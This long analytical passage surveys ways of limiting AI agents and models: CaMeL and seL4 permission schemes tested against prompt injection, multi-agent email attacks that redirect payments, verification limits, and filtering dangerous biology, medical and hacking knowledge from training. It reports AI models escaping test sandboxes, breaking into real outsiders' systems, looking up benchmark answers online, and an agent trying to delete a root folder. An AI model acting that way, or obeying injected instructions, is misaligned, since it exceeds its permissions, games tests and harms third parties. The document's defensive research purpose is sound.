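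Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with this by tracking where each piece of information came from. It uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work but never sees text from outside, and the quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

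1. The privileged model sees only the request and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's files, nothing happens, because this model has no tools and the program contains no such step.
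4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter asks the user.

The last two steps improve on a design that Willison, a programmer, proposed in 2023. His version also separated the two models but did not check the address, so an attacker who fooled the quarantined model could have changed where the message went.

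CaMeL depends on someone writing sensible rules and keeping them up to date. Users who have to approve many actions may start approving them without reading them. Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions on a web page, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from outside data.

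CaMeL limits an agent's actions by design, but nobody has proved that it works as intended. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that no theorem covers the programs its privileged model writes, and that it can leak information in some cases. They built an alternative with machine-checked proofs about its interpreter. In a banking test, attacks on an agent running on this alternative succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

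### Withholding functions with a verified kernel

Limits on agents usually depend on an operating system with millions of lines of code, any of which could contain a flaw. The seL4 kernel, a modern relative of Schell's security kernel, has only about 10,000 lines. Its developers proved that its code matches its specification, a stronger guarantee than Rust's compiler gives by ruling out one class of bug. A program running on seL4 starts with no access to anything outside itself and can use only the functions it holds permissions for.

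*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested agents running on the seL4 kernel with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The tests used 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack, each run three times. The agent had permission to use every function in one condition and only the functions its task needed in the other. The model saw the same list of functions in both, so any difference in results came from the kernel.

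Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when every function was available and 7% of the time when only the necessary ones were. The agent tried 2,095 times to call functions it had no permission to use, and the kernel blocked every call. To represent an attacker in full control of the agent, Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. The kernel still stopped 73% of the attacks that had succeeded when every function was available.

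Every attack that got through used only functions that the task required. In about half of them, the agent's task was to pay a bill, and it made a payment to the attacker. The kernel controls whether an agent may make payments but does not check who receives them. CaMeL's rules can check the recipient, so the two methods would work well together.

Alhindi gave each agent exactly the functions in the benchmark's own solution to the task. Someone who sets permissions before knowing the task would probably allow more, and then more attacks would succeed. The test is good evidence that strict permissions help, but it did not measure the benefit of formal proof, because it ran on a simulated computer with a build of seL4 that seL4's proofs do not cover.

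### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) provides the best outside measurement of CaMeL, which it tests on 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them small. The paper compares CaMeL with its own method, also called CapLite, which builds its rules from tool descriptions and the user's request. An agent using CapLite can send money only if the user stated or confirmed the recipient and the amount.

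*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tests CapScope, a method that sets a coding agent's permissions from the user's request and a list of file names, before the agent reads any file. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, the second agent gets only the permissions it needs for that part.

The table compares agents without each limit and with it.

| Limit | Tested on | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
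|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 15 mostly small models | 16.7% → 0.14% | 59% → 25% | 50% → 27% |
| CapLite | the same 15 models | 16.7% → 0% | 59% → 28% | 50% → 29% |
| seL4 permissions | one older model, GPT-4o mini | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% | 46% → 43% |
| CapScope | coding agents | 44–63% → 4% | not tested | 91–96% → 91% |

All four limits blocked most attacks, but they reduced the agent's useful work by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and models differ. The fall from 68% to 58% on seL4 could be due to chance, since there were only 37 tasks.

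CaMeL's large performance penalty seems to come mostly from the weakness of the models. Many often wrote programs that the interpreter could not run, and one did so in 68% of its attempts. CaMeL also used more than three times as much text per task as an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that the penalty from their extended version tended to shrink as models became more capable. Better models will probably not remove the penalty entirely, since Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

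Xu and colleagues also tested three methods in which the agent's own model writes the rules or plan that software then enforces. Attacks succeeded on 11 to 14 of the 15 models, depending on the method, because the software correctly enforced bad rules. Within two model families, attacks on two of these methods succeeded more often as the models got larger. Any scheme that relies on AI to write its own specification may have the same weakness.

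These percentages don't show how well a reliable limit holds up against someone who keeps trying. If an agent has no permission to make payments, the thousandth attempt to make it pay fails like the first, as long as the kernel works. Some kinds of attack still succeed, but the designer can work out in advance which ones.

### Teams of limited agents

A team of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a company's suppliers. Only one agent could read email from outside, and others approved or made the payments. No single agent could do all three of these things: read untrusted text, see private records and change anything important. But the agents passed messages to each other, so text from an email could still influence an agent with more power.

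In 40 test runs with one malicious email, the attacker's message reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the coordinator changed a supplier's bank details seven times. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier's name. In another 40 runs, none of the attacker's message reached any agent.

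Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness in teams where CaMeL protected every agent. Information that one agent treated as untrusted could reach another as part of a trusted request. CaMeL on each agent reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and an extension that keeps the labels when agents communicate reduced it to zero.

These failures resemble the example of the planner, coder and browser, where the danger came from how the parts were connected. But on seL4 the designer can list every connection before the system starts, and the kernel enforces that list. Alhindi's software used that list to find the unsafe combination in advance. Such a check would be harder with agents that create new agents as they work.

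### Harm through words and wrong rules

A limit on actions gives little protection against a model that does harm through what it says. An agent without access to a bank account can still write a misleading report to someone who has access. Containment verification can't prevent this, because its policy covers what an action does but not the meaning of any text it contains.

The AgentDojo results have the same gap. In 20 of the 949 attack cases, the attacker only wants the agent to include a certain sentence in its answer to the user. Xu and colleagues left these cases out of their count of successful attacks because CapLite isn't designed to prevent them.

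A proof also does not protect against a mistake in the specification. If the rules allow payments to any supplier on a list, and the list contains a fraudulent one, the software will enforce the rules perfectly and still allow payments to that supplier.

Some mistakes are much harder to notice. In one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, an AI system wrote a specification from a template that did not fit the program. The specification left part of the record of the agent's actions empty, so the rule about that part was true only because there was nothing to check. The specification still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and the proof was valid. Similarly, a rule that every file in a list must be permitted is always true if nothing ever adds files to the list. Ammann expects such problems to matter more as AI writes more proofs, because people will have to concentrate on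 checking the specifications and assumptions. Part of ARIA's programme funds tools to help people do this.

### Effects that bypass the checked software

Moon and Varshney assume that every effect passes through the verified software, an assumption they call "effect exclusivity." Their proof cannot establish this, because the assumption concerns how people install and connect the whole system.

Two kinds of failure in 2026 show why the assumption matters. In July, according to Alhindi, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only software meant to control their access to the outside. Formal verification might have helped, because it can find flaws in such software or prove that certain kinds are absent.

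It would have helped much less in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A proof about the intended test environment would still have been valid, but it would not have prevented the break-ins, because the models had a connection that was not supposed to exist.

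In October, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limit is much cruder than a verified interface, and it makes testing how a model behaves on the real web harder. But staff can check fairly easily whether a machine has a working connection, and a limit that is easy to inspect may be safer in practice than a more sophisticated one that depends on complicated configuration.

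The incidents also suggest that a developer should first make sure every route to the outside passes through one checkpoint, and only then try to prove that the checkpoint is correct. Moon and Varshney likewise recommend running verified frameworks inside an ordinary sandbox, which could contain some of the effects that bypass the framework.

### What the impossibility theorems show

Two mathematical papers from 2026 argue that no verifier can recognise every safe case. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether to let it run, under the rule that the program must never perform some forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.

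A program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and open the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproven claim, is that no such number exists. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to prove the program safe.

Other programs depend in the same way on whether some calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every calculation. Any gatekeeper that never clears an unsafe program must therefore fail to clear some safe ones. It can eventually catch every program that opens the safe by running each one and watching. It is harder still to check that a program never reveals a secret, or that it always answers eventually. For each of these rules, no method can confirm every case of compliance or every violation.

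A time limit makes these questions answerable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for that long and watch what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running the program.

These theorems do not show that gatekeepers are useless. A gatekeeper does not have to judge every program correctly. If O is the set of programs that it must allow and P is the set of all permitted programs, it only needs a set A that it can check, with

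O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The Linux kernel already does this for small extension programs, accepting only those it can prove safe. It therefore rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often safe programs are rejected in tiny abstract machines, using the simplest possible test, which accepts a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The test accepted 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. A more precise test would accept more, but the result suggests that crude tests may reject a larger share of safe systems as systems grow.

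The difficult cases were also rare among ordinary programs. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all of the unsafe ones. But an attacker would not choose programs at random, so these figures give little reassurance about deliberate attacks.

The theorems do not apply to software that checks each action as it happens. The kernel can refuse a payment when the agent attempts it, so it does not have to predict whether the agent ever will. Containment verification can therefore give a complete guarantee for its narrow set of rules. The theorems are more of a problem for a gatekeeper that must approve a whole plan in advance. Advance approval is necessary when harm comes from a combination of steps that each look acceptable.

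Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, but this one is weaker. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that for any sound system of proof there is a limit beyond which it cannot prove statements of the form

"x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

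The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such a statement for a very large n, a short program could search through possible proofs, find that one and print x. The program would need a fixed number of bits plus roughly log₂(n) more to specify n. If the fixed part took 1,000 bits and n were a million, the program would be about 1,020 bits long, which contradicts the proven statement that x needs more than a million.

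The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. It rules out proving compliance and complexity together, and the obstacle may lie entirely in proving complexity. For example, if the policy is that the speed in a vehicle's record must be at most 30, a simple program can check this for every record, however complex the rest of the record is.

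Pérez-Acle's results also suggest that designers should choose requirements that a system can satisfy by doing something visible. For example, a checker can confirm from a finite log that a program published a signed record before it first changed anything, but nobody can confirm in general that a program will never misuse a file.

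## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Software that checks an agent's actions can't stop a model from explaining how to do something dangerous. It also offers no protection once a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without that software. The safeguards of such an "open-weight" model have to be inside the model and survive retraining. Developers have tried two methods, unlearning and data filtering, to produce open-weight models that lack dangerous knowledge.

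### Why unlearning has been fragile

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to do badly on a collection of text it should forget, and as well as before on another collection it should remember.

One of the most effective methods, circuit breaking, works on the model's internal activity. Suppose h is the list of numbers that represents a passage inside the original model, and h′ is the corresponding list after the extra training. For harmful passages, circuit breaking changes the model until

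h · h′ ≈ 0,

which means that the new activity points in a direction unrelated to the old one. For harmless passages it keeps h′ close to h. The hope is that the rest of the model can no longer read the harmful information.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether circuit breaking had removed dangerous biology knowledge from models by training them further on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The protection quickly wore off. The articles could hardly have taught the models that biology, so the knowledge must have been in them all along. Companies routinely retrain models on their own documents, so they can also remove the safeguard by accident.

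Deliberate attacks are at least as effective. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps of retraining, each a small update to the model's weights. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest this is because models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone cut out one capability cleanly. Pre-training teaches a model almost everything in its data at once, and a developer who blocks one route to a piece of knowledge may leave others open.

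### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. Each model read about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models differed mainly in how much text about dual-use biology the researchers had removed. The filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search looked for terms that another language model had picked out of 24,453 documents on the subject. It passed about 92% of the pre-training documents straight away, because they contained fewer than two of the terms.
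2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged whether each one was about the unwanted subject or only used some of its vocabulary. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples.

The first stage needed little computing power and dealt with most of the text, so the second stage used only about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model did.

For the most heavily filtered model, the filtering skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keyword search caught. This removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase of training on more specialised, higher-quality text. A second version used both stages in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

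To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

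On the first test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than the circuit-broken ones. On the second, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the post-training methods withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles had undone circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and were not just failing to show it.

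But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly run thousands. They think finding good training material would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous text would be harder to gather. This difficulty might stop an individual, but probably not a government.

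The test may also overstate how well the filter works. The keywords, the retraining text and the test questions all came from the same project, so the filter was well matched to what the researchers measured. It might do worse on dangerous biology that the project did not cover. The filter also had limited expertise to remove, because the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model soon after it passed 50% on the original questions.

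### When someone supplies the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use information they are given. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when given the summary.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made models worse at both recalling the subject and using the passage. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to some other attacks. However, no combination withstood someone who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Retraining removes the circuit breaking, and the passage supplies the knowledge that filtering left out. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can easily do both.

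O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help. This is a good reply if the task depends on one fact in one paper, but it is less reassuring if the task requires finding and combining hundreds of papers, where a very capable model would help most. Their models were too weak to show how much this matters.

A company that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to give vetted vaccine researchers a model connected to a database of the missing material, while everyone else used the model without the database. That would avoid some of the harm that filtering does to legitimate work.

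The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had another model rewrite the documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

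### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must sometimes either leave in unwanted text or discard harmless text. Suppose a developer wants a model without medical knowledge, and a 1,000-token article about a village includes 50 tokens on how to treat cholera. Keeping the article trains the model on some medicine, while removing it also discards 950 harmless tokens.

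A model can learn from even short passages in its training documents. GPT-2 was trained on English documents but still picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford therefore built a filter that works on individual tokens, and they tried two versions. In the first, the model can still read the unwanted words but is not trained to predict them. The second also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

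The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. The aim was to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

Researchers compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents by training models with 521 million parameters after removing 3% to 50% of the tokens. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, filtering tokens caused a smaller loss of biology ability.

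The largest models gave similar results. After token filtering, they scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Another AI model rated their written answers to common health questions ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and four times less relevant and coherent. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect.

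This is encouraging for biology, but filtering tokens still made the models somewhat worse at predicting biology papers, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of whether a model could help with research. A vaccine developer may need exactly the part of biology that overlaps with medicine.

Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models were ten times as resistant to retraining as models treated with a leading unlearning method. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although Rathi and Radford had worried that a model that lacked medical knowledge might be harder to teach this.

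### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's most striking figure is that token filtering slowed their largest model's learning of medicine about 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. To calculate this, they measured each model's error in predicting medical text. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing power C makes an error E, and an unfiltered model would need only C* to get its error down to E. The slowdown is then

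C / C*.

A figure of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

If developers use computing power efficiently, a model's size grows roughly as the square root of the computing power used to train it. By this estimate, the largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, knows about as much medicine with token filtering as an unfiltered model with roughly 20 million. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million.

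The ratio is so large partly because error falls slowly as computing power increases. If error were proportional to C^(−0.05), for example, where C is computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown would make it about 56% higher and a 30-fold slowdown about 19% higher. Measured by error, token filtering would still be much better, but not 200 times better.

The exact figure is also less certain than it looks. A 20-million-parameter model would be smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained, so the figure seems to be extrapolated from their larger models.

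The slowdown also doesn't measure how much work an attacker would have to do. An attacker would start with the finished model and retrain it on medical text, which should take far less computing power than the original training. The tenfold advantage over unlearning is a better guide to the attacker's work.

The slowdown grew with model size, so filtering might hold leading systems back even more, relative to unfiltered ones. They could still be more dangerous than smaller filtered models, because a model's danger depends on how much it knows. If a leading model used a million times as much computing power as the largest model in the study, and the slowdown stayed at 7,000, the filtered model would know as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about 143 times the computing power of that largest model. It would therefore know more medicine than any model in the study, filtered or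 not. The slowdown would have to grow about as fast as computing power to keep the model equally ignorant. It grew more slowly in the study, where larger filtered models still got better at predicting medical text.

### Less hacking data at the frontier

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a model close to the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. The company removed material about cyberattacks from part of the training before publishing the weights.

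Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the company's announcement, Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the "mid-training" data, which is used for training after most of pre-training, and to security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

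It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack that ran code of its choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

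Without filtering, the new training would have added 57.2 percentage points. Filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. That slightly understates the effect, because scores bunch up near 100%. In log-odds, filtering removed about 27% of the gain, so most of the new skill remained on either measure.

The difference may matter even less to a patient attacker. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the filtered model would need a little over four attempts to match what the unfiltered one did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the filtered model would probably still fail at some however often the attacker tried.

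Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did not aim to make the model harmless. It argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review, and said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If the standard is staying behind the frontier, the filtering could count as a success even with a score of 81%. But that standard changes whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so it sets no fixed limit on what an open model can do.

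Tests since the release confirm that K3.1 Pro kept a lot of hacking skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it found that this gap had broadly held. If filtering had made K3.1 Pro much worse at hacking, the gap might have widened. But AISI had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so only Moonshot's own test measures what the filtering did.

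### Why so much skill remained

The filtering probably came too late to remove much of what the model had learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, which suggests that the company did not filter the original pre-training data or train a new model from scratch. If so, K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the beginning.

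Inherited knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because K3 had presumably read the same material and solved only a third of the tasks. The model learned to use that knowledge in later training, and most of the improvement remained when Moonshot removed the security data from that training. The most likely cause is the general training in coding and long tasks. A programmer fixing a memory error has to work out how a program can be made to write where it shouldn't, which an attacker also needs to know. Both also have to read unfamiliar code, form a guess, test it and try again when it fails.

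K3's score may understate its hacking ability, which would make the improvement look bigger than it was. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated that ability from only one benchmark of 41 tasks, so its estimate had a wide margin of error. According to Constantin, K3 also escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, so it could already cause trouble.

In its test, Moonshot also gave the model much of the information that filtering might have removed. The model received the program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did well when given the relevant text. Filtering might have made more difference if K3.1 Pro had needed to find the flaws without a hint.

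Or the filter may have missed a lot. Moonshot has not explained how it chose what to remove or how much it removed. Security advice is scattered through ordinary programming text, such as manuals, bug reports and comments in code, so a filter that removed only obvious hacking material would miss much of it.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it depends less on rare facts. Suppose a task needs a general skill, which the model applies successfully with probability s, and k specialised facts, each of which it knows or can work out with probability r. If these are independent, its chance of success is

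P = s · rᵏ.

Suppose a model with all the facts it needs succeeds at a task with probability s = 0.9, and filtering has cut the probability r that it has any given obscure fact to 0.5. A laboratory procedure that needs ten obscure facts would succeed about 0.1% of the time, while an attack on a program that needs one would succeed 45% of the time. If someone supplies all the facts, r becomes 1 and both succeed 90% of the time. Filtering lowers r, so it works best on tasks that need many facts the model can neither look up nor work out.

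A model can also work out facts it doesn't know more easily about software than about biology. It can run a program to see how the program handles some input, but it would need a laboratory to find out how a virus behaves.

Filtering seems to affect tendencies, such as rudeness, differently from knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that filtered out toxic or generally harmful text. Both found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that filtering can keep a model lastingly ignorant of precise facts found in a small share of documents, but can't prevent bad tendencies. They describe this as speculation.

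The table compares the four cases.

| Material removed | Largest model tested | When | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology | 6.9 billion parameters | From the start | Chance level on one test, some knowledge on another |
| Medicine | 1.8 billion | From the start | About chance level on two sets of exam questions |
| Toxic or harmful text | Under 2 billion | From the start | Sometimes less resistance to attack |
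| Cyberattack material | Nearly 3 trillion | Late in training | 81% of tasks, against 90.5% without filtering |

Moonshot's model differed from the biology and medicine models in subject, size and when the filtering took place. Any of these differences could explain the result, so the experiments don't establish that filtering works for facts and fails for skills. Biology also involves skills that the tests did not measure. Making a pathogen takes practical technique, and a model that helped with it might have to interpret images or use laboratory software. The successful experiments show only that developers can keep a small model from learning facts that it would otherwise recall in a test.

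### An experiment for frontier models

To find out which difference matters, a developer could train four versions of the same model:

- The first learns from all the data.
- The second has the dangerous material filtered out from the start of pre-training.
- The third has it filtered out only later, as Moonshot did.
- The fourth loses the same amount of unrelated text, to show how much of any decline comes simply from having less data.

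The developer would do this for biology and hacking, with models of several sizes, so that others could see whether the effect grows or shrinks as models improve. The largest models would need to be good enough to write working attacks or help plan real laboratory work, because otherwise there would be no dangerous skill to remove.

Outside testers would then test each version with and without reference documents, and with the tools an agent would normally have. They would also try to restore the missing ability within a fixed budget. The money and expert time this took would be more informative than the number of retraining steps. They would also test how well each version does the closest legitimate work, such as vaccine research and fixing software bugs.

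If hacking depends mainly on stored knowledge, filtering from the start should work much better than filtering late, and supplying documents should restore most of the lost ability. If it depends mainly on general coding, both filtered versions should score close to the unfiltered one, and the difference should shrink as the models get larger. Lowering the score much further would then require removing so much programming text that the model could no longer do ordinary coding. Comparing hacking and biology in models of the same size would also show whether biology is easier to leave out.

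The full experiment would be very expensive because it requires training several leading models from scratch. A developer could spend less by training the smaller versions first and using them to predict the result for a large model it already planned to build with filtering. If the prediction were right, there would be less need to train an unfiltered copy.

Developers could also publish more about the filtering they already do. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

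## What limits cost and whether they survive competition

Moonshot left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking skill, partly because people who defend software need it too. Most limits by design take something away from legitimate users, though how much depends on what the developer limits. A developer who imposes such a limit may lose those users to a competitor.

### What each kind of limit takes away

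Requiring a person to approve an agent's work takes time, but an early check can also save time. Suppose an agent works on a task for an hour, and the user spends two minutes checking its direction after ten minutes. If the agent has already gone wrong, the check saves the remaining 50 minutes. If the user's time and the agent's are equally valuable, the check is worthwhile when the agent goes wrong in the first ten minutes more than 4% of the time. The user's time is usually worth more, so the threshold is probably higher. As agents improve, the check comes to do almost nothing but delay the work, and users have more reason to drop it.

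Restricting what an agent can reach prevents it from completing some tasks. In the earlier tests of CaMeL, permissions enforced by the seL4 kernel, and similar methods, the loss ranged from almost none to more than half of the tasks agents would otherwise have completed.

A system limited to one field loses whatever it could have learned from others. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, a general model, did better on problems from an international programming contest than a version of its earlier model o1 adapted for that contest. Because o3 was also newer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, but it suggests that general progress can quickly overtake specialised work. Narrow systems do better where a field has its own kind of data, as with AlphaFold. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre writes that narrow systems also excel at speech recognition, image generation and game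 playing, though they may have weaknesses in unusual cases.

Leaving knowledge out of a model harms the people who need it, such as biologists and doctors. Security staff have a similar problem, since a model that is worse at attacking software is probably also worse at testing it.

A system with deliberately limited competence can't do the hardest tasks, which may be few but valuable. Suppose a company has 950 routine tasks worth $1 each and 50 hard ones worth $100 each. A system that can do only the routine tasks completes 95% of the tasks but provides only 16% of the value. Many people have no hard tasks, though, and can save a lot by using a less capable system. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on several benchmarks has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year.

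The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus describes a large toolkit for limiting AI in safety-critical roles, including sandboxes, unlearning and less intelligent systems, but judges that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are "not always reliable or competitive" in practice. Prominent advocates of limits, such as Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, contributed to it, so the judgment is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea.

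### Limits that developers already impose

Companies already limit their agents, often for commercial reasons. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of agents they were building for customers or staff. Each developer chose one risk and listed its causes and consequences, and what the team had done about them. The table gives the limits they described.

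| What the team limited | Developers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How freely the agent could vary its behaviour | 15 | The agent followed a fixed workflow |
| Which data and tools it had permission to use | 9 | It could never combine confidential sales data with a web search |
| How many tools it had, and how it could use them | 8 | Each tool had one narrow purpose |
| Whether it could act without approval | 7 | It asked before running a delete function |
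| How hard its goals were | 5 | The team gave it easier problems |

Each limit is probably more common than these numbers indicate. For example, a team that required approval because of some other risk would not be among the seven.

The developers' reasons had a lot to do with selling a product that worked. When they ranked risks, 14 considered how well the agent did its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 how bad a failure in service would be, and 11 whether it might break regulations. One developer's agent had alarmed the security team by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the computer's other files. Another developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. This made the product more adaptable but less repeatable, and the team later moved to a fixed workflow. The developers paid much less attention to harms beyond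 the product, such as job losses.

Limits also had drawbacks for developers. Twenty-two mentioned extra engineering work, 12 mentioned worse performance, and 10 said that reducing risk competed with other business priorities. One developer said of restricting an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

Seventeen developers also worried that their controls behaved inconsistently. Many teams used a second language model to check the first one's work, but the checker could also make mistakes. This is a reason to enforce limits with ordinary software where possible.

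All 35 developers worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues chose people who already had experience with these risks. Start-ups selling agents to consumers may well impose fewer limits.

### A full version for vetted users

Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by offering a limited version to the public and a full version to people they have vetted. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos had written a working attack on a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. It also reported that OpenAI had a similar scheme, which gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers and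 to government and corporate partners.

The full version can do a lot of good when responsible people use it. Anthropic's announcement of the models, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, credits them with helping defenders secure critical software and speeding up the development of new treatments. Life scientists and security teams can now apply for advanced capabilities through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

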